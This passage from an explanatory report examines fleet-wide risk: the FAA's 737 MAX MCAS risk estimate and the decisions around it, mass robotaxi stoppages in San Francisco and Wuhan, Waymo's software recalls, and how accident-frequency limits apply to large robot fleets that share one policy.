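| Fleet risk if nobody fixes the problem | 0.02 weighted events, or 3 deaths for aircraft with 150 or more people | Whether there is a safety issue |
| Individual risk if nobody fixes the problem | 10⁻⁷ per flight hour | Whether there is a safety issue |
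| Fleet risk until the fix is complete | The same as for fleet risk above, or 0.0067 weighted events or 1 death if the aim is to prevent a second airline disaster | How long the fix may take |
| Individual risk until the fix is complete | 10⁻⁶ per flight hour | Whether to take urgent action and minimise passenger flights |
| Individual risk until the fix is complete | 10⁻⁵ per flight hour | Whether to stop all passenger flights |

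In the example, individual risk is less than a fifth of the individual risk guideline, but fleet risk is 79 times the fleet risk guideline. A passenger would have little reason to avoid the aircraft, but the regulator is responsible for all 1,000 aircraft over 30 years and would have good reason to require a fix.

The two fleet-risk guidelines meet at 150 people, since 0.02 × 150 = 3. Above that size, the permitted number of accidents is inversely proportional to the number of people on board, as on a criterion line with a slope of −1. The FAA therefore gives large accidents no extra weight. The method also does not distinguish accidents that happen together from those that happen separately, so the fleet risk is the same whether ten aircraft crash in ten different years or on one afternoon.

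### The December 2018 estimate

FAA engineers completed their analysis of MCAS on 3 December 2018, five weeks after the Lion Air crash. They estimated that without a fix the fleet would have 15.4 fatal accidents and 2,921 deaths over its life, according to The Columbian's *Independent report recommends changes after FAA's faulty 737 MAX risk assessment*. That is 770 times the guideline of 0.02 accidents. The newspaper reports that above this guideline the FAA has to issue at least an airworthiness directive, a legally binding order to operators. In the Marco Eagle's *FAA had predicted Boeing 737 Max would have 15 more fatal crashes* (2019), Peter DeFazio, who chaired the House committee, mentioned analyses of other aircraft that had predicted ten or fewer accidents, and said he knew of no other certified airliner with a figure like this one.

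The estimate covered 4,800 aircraft, most of which Boeing hadn't yet built. Only 387 were in service when the second crash happened. The House report puts the fleet's expected life at 30 years, and the Marco Eagle puts it at about 45. The FAA assumed that each accident would kill everyone on board, plus five people on the ground for every 100 in the aircraft.

The FAA's most doubtful assumption was that 99 out of 100 crews would respond correctly when MCAS activated by mistake. If a correct response was all that prevented a crash, 15.4 accidents would correspond to about 1,500 such activations over the life of the fleet. The House committee thought the assumption far too optimistic, given that one of Boeing's test pilots had failed in the simulator.

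Robert Jones, a former FAA engineer, told The Columbian that he once chose such a number for a different aircraft by asking several FAA pilots. Their estimates varied widely, and he settled on 1 in 100 as a reasonable average. He said the process makes something qualitative look quantitative.

The figure hardly affects whether MCAS needed a fix. The fleet would fall below 0.02 accidents only if no more than about one crew in 77,000 failed to recover, and nobody believed pilots were that reliable.

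The result for individual risk is less clear. If the aircraft fly 3,000 hours a year for 30 years, 15.4 accidents come to about 0.04 per million flight hours, which is within the guideline of 0.1. But American Machinist's *US Investigator Raps Boeing and FAA for 737 MAX Certification* reports that an FAA analysis between the crashes found a risk of 2.68 fatalities per million flight hours. If that figure is an individual risk, it is 27 times the guideline and above the level at which engineers should consider urgent action under the draft handbook. The FAA's figure may be higher because the agency uses the most dangerous identifiable flights, such as those with a sensor that has already failed, instead of an average flight.

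### Why the aircraft kept flying

On 7 November 2018, before it finished the analysis, the FAA issued an emergency directive that required airlines to tell pilots how to recover if a faulty sensor made the stabiliser push the nose down. The directive didn't mention MCAS, according to FlightGlobal. An FAA review board considered the analysis on 11 December and accepted the directive as sufficient until Boeing changed the software, which the FAA expected by July 2019. Boeing said its own analysis led to the same conclusion.

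Officials gave several reasons for letting the aircraft fly. Ali Bahrami, the FAA's head of aviation safety, told House investigators that pilots are "part of the system" and that the FAA relies on them to handle some failures. The Washington Examiner's *'Clear from the beginning'* quotes an FAA representative who acknowledged that an unsafe condition had been obvious from the start, but said that safety analyses often overstate the danger. Roll Call's *FAA review predicted fatalities after first Boeing 737 Max crash* reports that the FAA described the estimate as a check on its decision to issue the directive.

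The FAA's decision looks more reasonable if one calculates the risk only until July. If 4,800 aircraft each fly for 30 years, the estimate implies one accident per 9,400 aircraft-years. About 400 aircraft flying for the seven months until the fix would accumulate about 230 aircraft-years, so the expected number of accidents would be 0.025, or a chance of about 1 in 40. With a 45-year life, the chance would be about 1 in 60. Both results are close to the ordinary guideline of 0.02 for the period before a fix, but well above the draft handbook's stricter value of 0.0067 for preventing a second disaster.

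This short-term result depends heavily on whether the pilots recover. The table varies only the share of crews who fail to recover, with an assumed life of 30 years.

| Crews who fail to recover | Fatal accidents over the fleet's life | Expected accidents before July 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 1.5 | 0.0025 |
| 1 in 100, as the FAA assumed | 15.4 | 0.025 |
| 1 in 10 | 154 | 0.25 |
| 1 in 2 | 770 | 1.2 |

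The last row has some support from experience. The day before the Lion Air crash, another crew flew the same aircraft with the same faulty sensor and landed safely. So one of the two crews known to have faced the problem by December 2018 had crashed. Two cases are very little evidence, and the directive had since given pilots instructions. But the FAA's draft handbook now advises engineers to start from the observed rate unless circumstances suggest otherwise. With a rate of one in two and the other inputs unchanged, the FAA would have expected about one more crash before the fix.

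Boeing delivered nearly 150 more aircraft between the two crashes. In February 2019, FAA officials described the Lion Air accident to DeFazio as a "one-off", although the agency's analysis had predicted another crash every two or three years once the fleet was large. The House committee couldn't establish which senior officials had seen the estimate. Bahrami knew of the method but said he wasn't familiar with the details of this analysis.

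After the Ethiopian crash, China, Britain, France and several other countries grounded the aircraft before the United States did. On the evening of 12 March, the FAA's acting head said its review gave no basis for a grounding. The FAA completed another TARAM analysis that day and grounded the aircraft on 13 March, a decision which it says the analysis supported. The FAA lifted the grounding order in November 2020, after Boeing changed the software to compare both sensors and activate MCAS only once for each high reading.

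Three months before the second crash, the FAA thus had a risk estimate for the whole fleet that was hundreds of times above the guideline. Nothing in the method required the FAA to ground the aircraft, so it did not. The National Academies' *Evaluation of the Transport Airplane Risk Assessment Methodology* (2022) explains that only the FAA's Administrator can decide to ground aircraft. Engineers have no numerical threshold for recommending it, and the Academies' committee thought they shouldn't have one.

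There is a reasonable case for that view. Lifetime fleet risk includes accidents to aircraft that may not exist for twenty years, so it is a poor measure of whether to stop flights now. A threshold would also make the decision depend heavily on guesses like the 1 in 100. But the FAA could require a step short of grounding, in which the Administrator reviews any result far above the guideline and explains in writing why flights should continue. The committee called it critical that the Administrator and senior staff know about and understand such results.

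### The National Academies' review and the draft handbook

Congress ordered the Academies' review after the crashes. The FAA refused to discuss the December 2018 analysis with the committee, so the committee's 13 recommendations concern the method in general.

The National Academies found that the FAA used only qualitative judgement to assess common-cause failures, which aren't independent of one another, and recommended that it consider the quantitative methods nuclear engineers use. They also found that the FAA's method for estimating fleet risk had no proper way to assess the reliability of pilots, cabin crew and maintenance workers, and asked for better methods for software. The method didn't refer to the fault trees, diagrams of how failures combine, that manufacturers prepare for certification.

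The wrong sensor reading that activated MCAS also set off several cockpit warnings, which one member of Congress called "a cacophony". The same fault therefore created the emergency and made it harder for the pilots to understand. An analyst who multiplies the frequency of sensor failures by the pilot error rate for a simple stabiliser fault will underestimate the risk.

The committee also criticised the FAA for giving single numbers with little account of their uncertainty. Engineers sometimes changed one input at a time to see how much the result moved, but only at their own discretion, and the guidance didn't explain how uncertainty should affect a decision. The committee wanted the FAA to study independent peer review for important cases. It also found that the agency had only one recognised expert in the method. Jeff Guzzetti, a committee member, told The Columbian that there had once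 been two or three.

A later review by the Transportation Department's Inspector General similarly found that the FAA hadn't changed its guidance on these assessments in more than a decade and lacked measurable data on human factors, AVweb reports. The Inspector General recommended that the FAA update the handbook with current safety data, check whether its guideline values still met the agency's needs, and set formal training requirements for engineers and managers, according to HSToday.

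*FAA Publishes Risk Assessment Guidance for Public Comment* (2025), from MARPA, an association of aircraft parts makers, describes a new draft handbook that the FAA released for comment in March 2025. The draft recommends that engineers test high and low values when they have to rely on judgement, particularly about human reliability, advice that would have been useful in 2018. However, it recommends varying only one or two inputs and not setting everything to its worst value at once, which falls short of the full uncertainty analysis that the Academies wanted. It also advises against deliberately cautious estimates, because these could divert the FAA's limited resources from other problems.

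The draft gives little guidance on dependence between events. It suggests only that engineers consider consulting a specialist section of the FAA when the probabilities in a chain aren't independent. The nuclear method that the Academies suggested would at least require engineers to estimate how much the events depend on each other.

The new handbook would replace the 2011 one, but the FAA doesn't appear to have issued a final version. By December 2025, the agency's list of *Aviation Safety Draft Documents Open for Comment* no longer included any policy drafts. Industry has its own guidelines for aircraft in service, SAE International's *ARP5150B Safety Assessment of Transport Airplanes in Commercial Service*, revised in August 2026.

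In the draft, the FAA states that its guideline values are "not risk thresholds that limit or compel safety action". The accompanying policy, the FAA's *Risk Assessment Methodology for Transport Category Airplanes*, treats the calculated risk as one factor among several. If the FAA adopts both documents unchanged, it could still keep an aircraft flying after another estimate of 15.4 accidents.

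## Robotaxi fleets in San Francisco and Wuhan, and Waymo's recalls

The two 737 MAX crashes happened months apart, but robotaxis in one city can all encounter the same trigger on the same evening. This happened in San Francisco in December 2025 and probably in Wuhan in March 2026, and large numbers of driverless taxis stopped in traffic. No deaths were reported in either city. Waymo, the Alphabet company whose cars stopped in San Francisco, has also recalled thousands of robotaxis at a time because of flaws in their shared software. In at least two cases, incidents continued after the first remedy.

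### The San Francisco blackout

On Saturday 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to about 130,000 homes and businesses in San Francisco, nearly a third of the power company's customers in the city according to Fortune (2025). Traffic lights went dark on many main roads. Waymo had about 1,000 robotaxis in the city, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025), and just over 800 of them entered the affected area between noon and 11 p.m.

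A single Waymo car can easily handle a dark traffic light. Its software treats the light as a four-way stop, where vehicles take turns. Sometimes the car also sends a question to a remote assistant and waits for the answer. The assistant is a staff member who can advise the car but doesn't steer it. Waymo reports in its blog post about the outage, *Autonomously navigating the real world*, that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But the outage caused a spike in questions, and the staff fell behind. Cars waiting for an answer stayed where they were, sometimes in the middle of an intersection.

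The city's supervisors held a hearing in March 2026 on the outage. The Voice of San Francisco reports that a Waymo director told them the cars had coped well at first, but that the questions multiplied as the blackout went on into the evening. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) reports that Waymo's data show 1,593 stoppages of at least two minutes each. KQED and SFCTA, the county transportation authority, both say that more than 1,500 robotaxis stalled. They have probably mistaken stoppages for cars, since only about 800 cars were in the area and each stopped about twice on average.

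Stalled robotaxis delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes and got in firefighters' way at two fires, including the substation fire that had caused the blackout, according to SFCTA. City staff called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times, and one dispatcher spent 53 minutes on hold. Waymo told KQED that its own crews or tow trucks had to collect 62 cars and that first responders moved two. At a state hearing in January, its representative had described only a "small number of instances" in which cars obstructed first responders, according to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026).

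Waymo didn't suspend the service immediately. Its practice was to let passengers finish their trips, and the power company's forecasts of when power would return were too optimistic. Mayor Daniel Lurie called Waymo's chief executive and asked the company to take its cars off the roads. Waymo had them pull over, brought them back to its depots in groups, and restarted the service on Sunday afternoon. The city's light rail and the regional trains also had to cut services during the blackout, but the robotaxis were unusual in stopping where they blocked other traffic.

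### How the questions piled up

At first, outside experts suspected that the cars had lost their mobile connection. Bryant Walker Smith suggested in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* that the software might instead have rejected the advice it received, or that there might have been more questions than the staff could handle. Waymo's account, published three days after the outage, supports the last explanation.

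Waymo has about 70 remote assistants for a national fleet of about 3,000 cars, or one for every 43. An example with invented numbers shows how quickly such a system can fall behind. Suppose 20 assistants are on duty and each question takes a minute to answer, so they can answer 1,200 an hour. On a normal evening, the cars send 900 questions an hour. If the questions are independent, the hourly total has a standard deviation of only 30, and the staff will almost never fall behind for long.

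A blackout then raises the number of questions by two thirds, to 1,500 an hour. The backlog grows by 300 an hour, so after the first hour a car that sends a new question waits 15 minutes for an answer instead of seconds.

Smith noticed pictures of robotaxis stuck behind other robotaxis, and pointed out that staff might have to free certain cars first. He thought this would be difficult for a company whose systems treat each car as independent. The NRC distinguishes common-cause failures from cascades, and the San Francisco outage was both. A shared trigger stopped the first cars, and those cars blocked others that had no difficulty with the signals.

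Waymo introduced the confirmation questions as a precaution in its early days, and they worked well in smaller outages. They do little harm with 50 cars on the road but can block a district with 800, even though no individual car drives any worse.

After the outage, Waymo updated all its cars with information about regional power cuts, so that they cross dark traffic signals with less hesitation. It also revised its emergency plans and the training for its hotline staff. At the March hearing, its representatives said they had improved staffing for major incidents, but they couldn't say how many people they had added and declined to say how long the stalled cars had blocked traffic. A California law gave robotaxi companies until 1 July 2026 to set up a phone line on which first responders can reach a person within 30 seconds.

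The update shifts some of the cars' dependence from a small group of people to one piece of software. If the software misjudges some kind of dark intersection, fewer assistants will be in a position to notice. The update was probably still the right change, because the rule for a dark signal is simple and the cars had already followed it thousands of times.

It did not prevent the next jam, which had a different trigger. On 4 July 2026, more than 30 Waymo cars got stuck in the only parking area for San Francisco's fireworks show, and others stopped in traffic lanes and trapped the city's shuttle buses, according to KQED's *San Francisco Mayor Daniel Lurie Calls on State* (2026). *Waymo robotaxis stalled and caught fire on July 4* (Popa, 2026) reports that some ran out of charge and one drove over a lit firework and caught fire. The head of the local firefighters' union described robotaxis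 that travel in a long line and all turn into "paperweights" when the first one meets a situation it can't handle. Waymo replied that it had served other big events successfully, including World Cup matches. In his letter to the state, Lurie asked that companies be required to prove their cars can handle large crowds before deploying them.

### The stoppage in Wuhan

Baidu, a Chinese internet company, runs robotaxis under the name Apollo Go. On 31 March 2026, police in Wuhan began receiving reports at 8:57 p.m. that its cars were blocking roads, according to Caixin Global's *Baidu's Apollo Go Robotaxis Suffer Mass Malfunction on Wuhan Roads* (2026). In a video published by The Paper, a Shanghai news outlet, a traffic police officer put the number of cars at 100 or more. Baidu has over 1,000 robotaxis in Wuhan, according to Caixin, so 100 cars would be less than a tenth of the fleet. The others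 may have kept driving, or some may have stopped where nobody reported them.

The police attributed the stoppage to a suspected "system failure". According to Firstpost's version of the Reuters report, they said the passengers had got out safely and there were no injuries.

The passengers' accounts sound more alarming. In Jiemian News' *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale*, Lu Guanggu says his car stopped abruptly on an elevated section of a ring road, and a trip of about 20 minutes took nearly two hours. Customer service didn't answer, and the app still showed the trip as active. After about half an hour, the car played a recorded message attributing the stop to a "network issue". Reuters' *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say* (2026) adds that passengers could open the doors, but some stayed inside because of the heavy traffic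 and called the police. Online videos showed that other vehicles had rear-ended some of the cars. This is consistent with the police account, since a minor collision need not injure anyone.

Baidu had not announced a cause by the time the service resumed, and most explanations are guesses. According to EVMagz, industry insiders quoted by The Paper thought that a built-in safety response had stopped the cars. Together with the recorded message, this suggests that the cars lost contact with Baidu's servers and that each then stopped as designed. This account is plausible, but it relies on an automated announcement and unnamed sources, and it doesn't explain why the connection failed or why some passengers had to wait so long.

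If the guess is right, Baidu's cars had nobody to send questions to, whereas Waymo's cars in San Francisco could still send questions but got answers too slowly. A larger staff could have helped in San Francisco but not in Wuhan, where the cars would have needed a safe way to leave the road without a connection.

Semafor's *China slows robotaxi rollout after system failure* (2026) reported at the end of April that the Chinese authorities had responded by halting new robotaxi licences, ordering a review and barring companies from adding cars to their fleets. These restrictions covered the whole industry, including companies whose cars had not stopped, which makes sense if the authorities suspected that other fleets had the same weakness. A limit on fleet size also limits how many cars can stop at once.

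The freeze ended in July, and service partially resumed in August. That month China also released a mandatory national standard for automated driving, which takes effect in July 2027. To prevent another failure like the one in Wuhan, such a standard would have to restrict where a car may stop and make the operator show that it can move a large number of stopped cars quickly. Requiring only that each car stop safely when communication or remote help fails would not be enough, because Baidu's cars may well have met that requirement.

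### A safe stop repeated across a fleet

Engineers often design a machine to stop when something goes wrong. For automated cars, they call the state that the car should reach a "minimal risk condition". A car at "Level 4", the level that Waymo claims for its system, should be able to reach that state without a driver. The definition doesn't specify how safe the stop has to be, and Smith says he has spent four years pressing for a minimum. In his view, if a car pauses in a live traffic lane where a human driver would not, it arguably belongs at Level 3. (Level 3 cars need a person who is ready to take over.)

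Stopping is often the best response for a single robotaxi that can't handle a situation. Other drivers go around it, and a technician collects it within the hour. When many robotaxis stop at once, the danger grows faster than the number of stopped cars, because each one leaves less room for other traffic to get past.

Suppose a district has 200 intersections, and a stalled car blocks the one it stands in. An ambulance can take any of three routes to a patient, and each route has 20 intersections that the others don't use. A single stalled car can block only one route, leaving the other two open. Ten cars stalled at random intersections will block all three routes about 26% of the time, and a hundred will block all three almost every time.

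A tow truck or a police officer can clear an intersection, and ambulances can use the sidewalk or the wrong lane. But crews can clear only a limited number of intersections at once, and they have to reach the stalled cars on the roads those cars are obstructing.

Railways avoid much of this problem. If a fault turns all the signals red, trains wait on tracks where the signalling system keeps other trains away. A city street has no such protection, so a robotaxi should at least try to reach the kerb before it stops. To do that, it must be able to drive on without help just when there is least reason to trust its software. Designers have to weigh the risk of driving that short distance against the risk of stopping in a lane. Stopping usually looks safer for a single car, but driving to the kerb may look safer if 100 other cars are about to stop too.

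Philip Koopman, an expert on automated-vehicle safety, told Axios that the blackout was a preview of an earthquake. A strong earthquake could knock out the power, the traffic signals and the mobile network within the same minute. The cars would face both the problem they had in San Francisco and the one suspected in Wuhan, at a time when far more people than usual needed an ambulance.

### Robotaxis that passed school buses

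The fleet stoppages were short and easy to notice. The flaws behind Waymo's recalls were in thousands of cars for weeks or years and caused an incident only when a car met a particular situation. In the United States, a company that finds a safety defect must report it to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). Because Waymo owns its cars, it can carry out a recall by updating their software.

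The first of the two recalls concerned school buses. Drivers must stop while a school bus flashes its red lights and extends its stop arm, since children may be crossing. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo explains that some of its cars stopped correctly but then drove on too early. The software had long included a feature that keeps cars from obstructing buses. A release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the software predicts what other road users will do. With the new predictions, the software could classify a car that had stopped for a school bus as blocking the bus, and move the car to clear the road.

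Neither part was unreasonable by itself, and the old feature had caused no such behaviour before the new release. All 3,067 cars that ran the software had the flaw. Waymo found the first known case on 22 September and linked 12 traffic citations to the flaw, the last from 14 November. There were no collisions.

Waymo seems to have released the software in stages, since it reached most of the fleet only in mid-September. A staged release could easily miss a flaw this rare. If 5% of the fleet had run the new version for four weeks, the expected number of citations would have been 0.33, based on the twelve that the whole fleet received in about seven weeks. The chance of no citations would have been about 70%. Police don't see every violation, so the true rate was higher, but a trial on a few cars would still have been a weak test.

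Waymo's engineers identified the cause in October and sent out a software fix between 5 and 17 November, 56 days after the first known case. The company decided on a formal recall in December, when the cars already had the fix.

In a letter that NHTSA has published, the school district in Austin, Texas, counted 19 violations since the start of the school year. Five came after Waymo had written on 5 November that updates were in place. In one violation, a car drove past while a student was still in the road. The update did not reach every car until 17 November, so some of the five may have involved the old software.

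According to NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report by the federal accident investigators, an empty Waymo car in Austin stopped for a school bus on 12 January 2026. The car sent a remote assistant in Michigan a query about whether the bus had its signals on. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Five cars with human drivers also passed the stopped bus, one of them directly behind the Waymo. The assistant's mistake affected only one car, but if the software had made the same misjudgement, any of 3,000 cars could have repeated it that morning.

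Talk1370 reports another case in Austin on 25 March. In November 2026, NHTSA opened a new inquiry, covering 2,895 cars, into whether the recall had worked. According to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query*, the agency found that most of the reported incidents had happened after 17 November 2025, when every car was supposed to have the remedy. Waymo may have removed the fault it described in its filing. If so, the cars had other ways to fail at the same task that the recall did not address.

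### Robotaxis in freeway work zones

Waymo issued the second recall after cars drove at speed into closed freeway lanes, where road crews may be working. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) covers 3,871 cars and gives two causes. The software sometimes failed to recognise a construction zone, and sometimes prioritised avoiding another hazard on the freeway. The table also includes later incidents from a new recall in November, as reported in Rivers's *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (2026).

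| Date in 2026 | Cars that entered closed lanes | Waymo's response |
|---|---|---|
| 11 April | 1, in Phoenix | Review began on 20 April |
| 19 April | 5, in Phoenix | Restricted freeway driving until it had better information about planned closures |
| 18 May | 7, in the San Francisco Bay Area | Restricted freeway driving again; sent out new software from 16 June and resumed from 25 June |
| 1 October to 6 November | 8 | |
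| 9 November | 3 | Stopped freeway driving in all its cities |

Twelve of the first 13 entries happened on two days. If the 13 had fallen at random over the 38 days from 11 April to 18 May, the chance of at least one day having five or more would be about one in 2,000. Waymo restricted freeway driving for part of that period, which makes such a cluster somewhat less surprising. In Phoenix, the cars drove past ramp-closure signs, and in the Bay Area they drove between cones. Several cars in succession could enter a single badly handled closure because they all ran the same software and the later cars received no information about what had happened to the first.

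Human drivers sometimes follow each other into a closed lane too, and Waymo's filing doesn't say how many did so at the same places.

As part of the June remedy, Waymo updated its software to recognize construction zones better, rank them above other freeway hazards and slow the car if it might already be in one. Waymo also changed its operations to better identify planned closures, and gave remote assistants more ability to help a car that had entered one.

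The remedy did not work well enough. Waymo had 13 entries in 38 days before the remedy and 11 in the 40 days up to 9 November. The rate per mile could still have fallen, because the fleet had grown and may have driven more freeway miles. The November figures also count closed lanes in general, which may be a slightly wider category. Even so, an effective remedy should have made a clearer difference.

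California's Department of Motor Vehicles banned Waymo from the state's freeways from 11 November, citing an "imminent hazard to public safety". *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026) reports that three cars had entered a construction closure near Burlingame, and that another had tried to overtake highway patrol officers who were slowing traffic on purpose. Waymo then stopped freeway driving in its other markets. At the end of November it recalled all 4,488 of its cars, and the remedy for now is to keep them off freeways. Waymo said the 11 incidents involving closed lanes had caused no collisions or injuries. A separate recall on the same day concerned cars that failed to stay stopped when police signalled by hand, a fault Waymo had already corrected with new software.

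Shared software also lets an operator protect every car after a single mistake. On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car detected deep water on a road with a 40 mph limit, slowed but still drove into it. That day, the company restricted all 3,791 of its driverless cars at times and places with a higher risk of floods, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). When a human driver makes that mistake, other drivers usually learn nothing from it. However, Waymo acted this quickly by keeping cars away from the danger, as it later did with the freeways. Teaching the software to handle the situation took longer, and for work zones the first attempt failed.

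### What an F-N curve would record

The blackout, the stoppage in Wuhan and the entries into work zones would not appear on an F-N curve drawn from the companies' records, because the curve begins at one death.

Waymo's average safety figures also look good. The company told San Francisco's supervisors that its cars in the city have 88% fewer serious-injury crashes than human drivers. That can be true even if the fleet has a small chance of blocking a third of the city in an emergency, because crash statistics measure how individual cars perform on ordinary days.

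Even if a stoppage killed people, the curve would probably leave out most of the deaths. Suppose that in a future blackout, stalled robotaxis delay 20 ambulances, and each delay raises the patient's chance of dying by five percentage points. On average, the delays would cause one extra death, and the chance of at least one is 64%. But nobody could tell which patients would have lived if the ambulance had arrived sooner. The records would show 20 seriously ill people, some of whom died in hospital, and no robotaxi accident. To include these deaths, an analyst would have to estimate them with a model, as engineers do for deaths that occur because a large accident overloads hospitals.

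If the delayed ambulance in San Francisco had led to a death that everyone blamed on Waymo, it would appear on the graph as one accident with one victim, the same as if a single car had killed a pedestrian. The two cases would need almost entirely different remedies.

A regulator could draw a second curve, with the number of cars that stop at once on the horizontal axis instead of deaths. Some data already exist. At least 30 cars stopped together on three occasions in less than seven months, in San Francisco in December 2025, in Wuhan in March 2026 and in San Francisco again in July. This rate overestimates the long-run frequency because the count begins with the first event, and it combines two operators with different fleets. The estimate would improve if every operator had to report its stoppages. At the state hearing in January 2026, Waymo refused to disclose how many stoppages the blackout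 had caused, claiming the number was a trade secret, and a judge reprimanded the company.

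## A fleet of 10,000 robots running one learned policy

The robotaxis that stopped in San Francisco and Wuhan came from fleets of about 1,000 cars each. Makers of humanoid robots now work on a larger scale, shipping more than 16,000 machines in the third quarter of 2026 and more than 38,000 in the year so far, according to Counterpoint Research figures in HumanoidMegaHub's *The global humanoid robot index*. Most of the growth came from theme parks, shops and other public venues, where few people have any training in how to behave around a robot.

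Shipment figures don't show how many robots share a learned policy. AgiBot, the largest maker, had built 20,000 humanoids by September (Global Times, *Humanoid robot firms including AgiBot report rapid revenue growth*, 2026), but a maker can sell several models with different software. PrimeBOT announced its 10,000th personal robot on 8 November, 14 days after its 5,000th (Zhang, *PrimeBOT’s 10,000th personal robot rolls off production line*, 2026). If all 10,000 run one policy, half of that fleet left the factory within two weeks.

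The reported numbers for a single learned model are much smaller. Amazon runs a model with 62 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training) on 500 robots, HumanoidMegaHub reports. Amazon has a million robots in more than 300 buildings, and The Robot Report says another model, DeepFleet, coordinates their movement to cut travel times by 10%. DeepFleet isn't a learned policy in the sense used here, because it manages traffic across a whole floor, which Amazon Science's *Amazon builds first foundation model for multirobot coordination* describes as a grid of cells that robots can occupy. A mistake in it would probably jam a warehouse rather than make a robot drop a load on someone.

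Robots with the same policy can still behave differently. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of the field, mentions differences in camera placement, fingertip wear, controller settings and firmware between machines that share a model name. These differences may keep some robots from failing with the rest.

Most systems run a robot's model on the robot itself or on a computer beside it. *ROSA* (Jiang, Clemons and colleagues, 2026) proposes that all the robots in a factory instead share one pool of powerful processors over the network, which improves performance and saves battery power. The system includes ways to handle failures, but all the robots would depend on that network.

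### Robots that train together

Researchers have also begun to let groups of robots improve one policy while they work. In an AgiBot study, *Learning while Deploying* (2026), 16 two-armed robots pooled their experience of eight tasks, such as restocking groceries, and their shared policy reached an average success rate of 95%.

*Learning from Fleet Experience* did this with up to 96 robots and five tasks, including folding clothes and assembling a stool. The final policies succeeded in 93.3% to 99.2% of trials, with 120 trials per task on two robots not used in training. For packing phones, the only task that used all 96 robots, the success rate rose from 79.2% to 98.3%. People operating the robots by remote control did worse on every task, by an average of 16.7 percentage points.

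During the 96-robot run, which lasted a little under seven hours excluding the lunch break, 22 of the robots had a total of 30 faults. The researchers grouped faults that began within two minutes of each other and counted 19 events, or one every 22 minutes. Most of the faults began in a computer or the network, and nine began in the robot's own hardware. The fleet lost 1.3% of its working time to the faults. In the ten minutes after a typical event, the robots completed 99% as many tasks as in the ten minutes before it.

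Each fault affected only a few robots. But all 96 received their actions over one dedicated link from a policy running in a remote computing cluster, and a failure of that link could have stopped every robot. Seven hours without a link failure is very weak evidence that the link is reliable, because it rules out, with 95% confidence, only failure rates above about one every 2.3 hours.

### Security flaws across whole product lines

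Security researchers have found weaknesses in far larger groups of robots. In February 2026, a software engineer trying to steer his new DJI Romo vacuum cleaner with a game controller found that DJI's servers gave him owner access to nearly 7,000 of them in 24 countries (Lichtenberg, 2026, in Fortune). OECD's *Security Flaw in DJI ROMO Robot Vacuums Exposes Thousands to Privacy Breach* (2026) records that the flaw gave access to cameras and microphones and allowed remote control until DJI issued a fix. Similar access to robots strong enough to lift a person could cause much more physical harm.

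Different kinds of robot can also share a flaw. In September 2025, two researchers disclosed a weakness that let an attacker take complete control of four models from the Chinese maker Unitree, two four-legged and two humanoid. IEEE Spectrum's *Exploit Allows for Takeover of Fleets of Unitree Robots* (2025) reports that an infected robot could infect others nearby without human help. The demonstration the researchers published only made a robot restart. The researchers had first contacted Unitree in May, and the company said at the end of September that it had completed most of the fixes.

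Five months before that disclosure, after a backdoor was discovered in an older model, Unitree said its newer robots had a "more secure upgraded version" and were unaffected, according to Axios' *Chinese robotics manufacturer left backdoor in product* (2025). That may well have been true of the backdoor, but the newer robots turned out to share a different flaw. Víctor Mayoral-Vilches, who runs a robot security company, told IEEE Spectrum that researchers concentrate on Unitree because its robots are affordable and easy to get. Other makers' robots could have similar flaws that nobody has looked for.

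As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have traced an accident that killed several people to a policy that robots shared. The 737 MAX crashes are the closest case, but MCAS followed rules that engineers had written. For now, any estimate of how often a robot fleet might kill many people has to come from a model.

### Two deaths a year

In this invented example, 10,000 household robots run one policy. Each works 2,000 hours a year, so the fleet works 20 million robot-hours a year. At 10⁻⁷ deaths per robot-hour, the robots kill two people a year on average.

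If each robot regularly works near ten people, the fleet exposes 100,000 people, each with a yearly risk of 20 in a million. That is a fifth of HSE's upper limit for members of the public, so individual risk alone would give a British regulator little reason to object.

Nearly all the deaths, 1.98 a year, happen one at a time. The other 0.02 a year, or 1% of the total, comes from a faulty update that reaches every robot in one night and causes one robot in a hundred to kill somebody. Such an update occurs once in 5,000 years on average.

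If accidents occur independently, a type of accident that happens f times a year on average and kills N people each time adds fN to the expected number of deaths per year and fN² to the variance.

| Type of accident | Deaths, N | Frequency per year, f | Expected deaths, fN | Variance, fN² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One robot kills one person | 1 | 1.98 | 1.98 | 1.98 |
| A faulty update reaches the whole fleet | 100 | 0.0002 | 0.02 | 2.00 |
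| Total | | 1.9802 | 2.00 | 3.98 |

The trigger causes 1% of the expected deaths but half of the variance, because N is 100 and each of its deaths counts 100 times as much toward the variance. If the trigger occurred once in 500 years, it would cause 10% of the expected deaths and 92% of the variance.

The operator would almost certainly never notice. The fleet kills five people or fewer in about 98% of years, and ten years of records have a 99.8% chance of containing no such night. A statistician who calculated the variance from those records would get about 1.98 and could not tell that the true value was twice that.

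### The fleet against limits for one site

The trigger has a frequency of one in 5,000 per year, which is exactly the British limit for accidents with 50 or more deaths, so the fleet just passes. It does worse on the lines that Britain, Hong Kong and the Netherlands drew for hazardous sites.

| Limit | Allowed frequency per year | Fleet's frequency per year | Fleet's frequency ÷ limit |
|---|---|---|---|
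| British point, 50 or more deaths | 0.0002 | 0.0002 | 1 |
| British line (slope −1), 100 or more deaths | 0.0001 | 0.0002 | 2 |
| Hong Kong line, 100 or more deaths | 0.00001 | 0.0002 | 20 |
| Dutch line, 100 or more deaths | 0.0000001 | 0.0002 | 2,000 |
| British line extended to one death | 0.01 | 1.98 | 198 |

To satisfy the Dutch line, the operator would have to make the trigger 2,000 times rarer, so that it happened once in ten million years. On the British line, though, the ordinary accidents look much worse than the trigger, exceeding the limit by a factor of 198 compared with the trigger's factor of 2.

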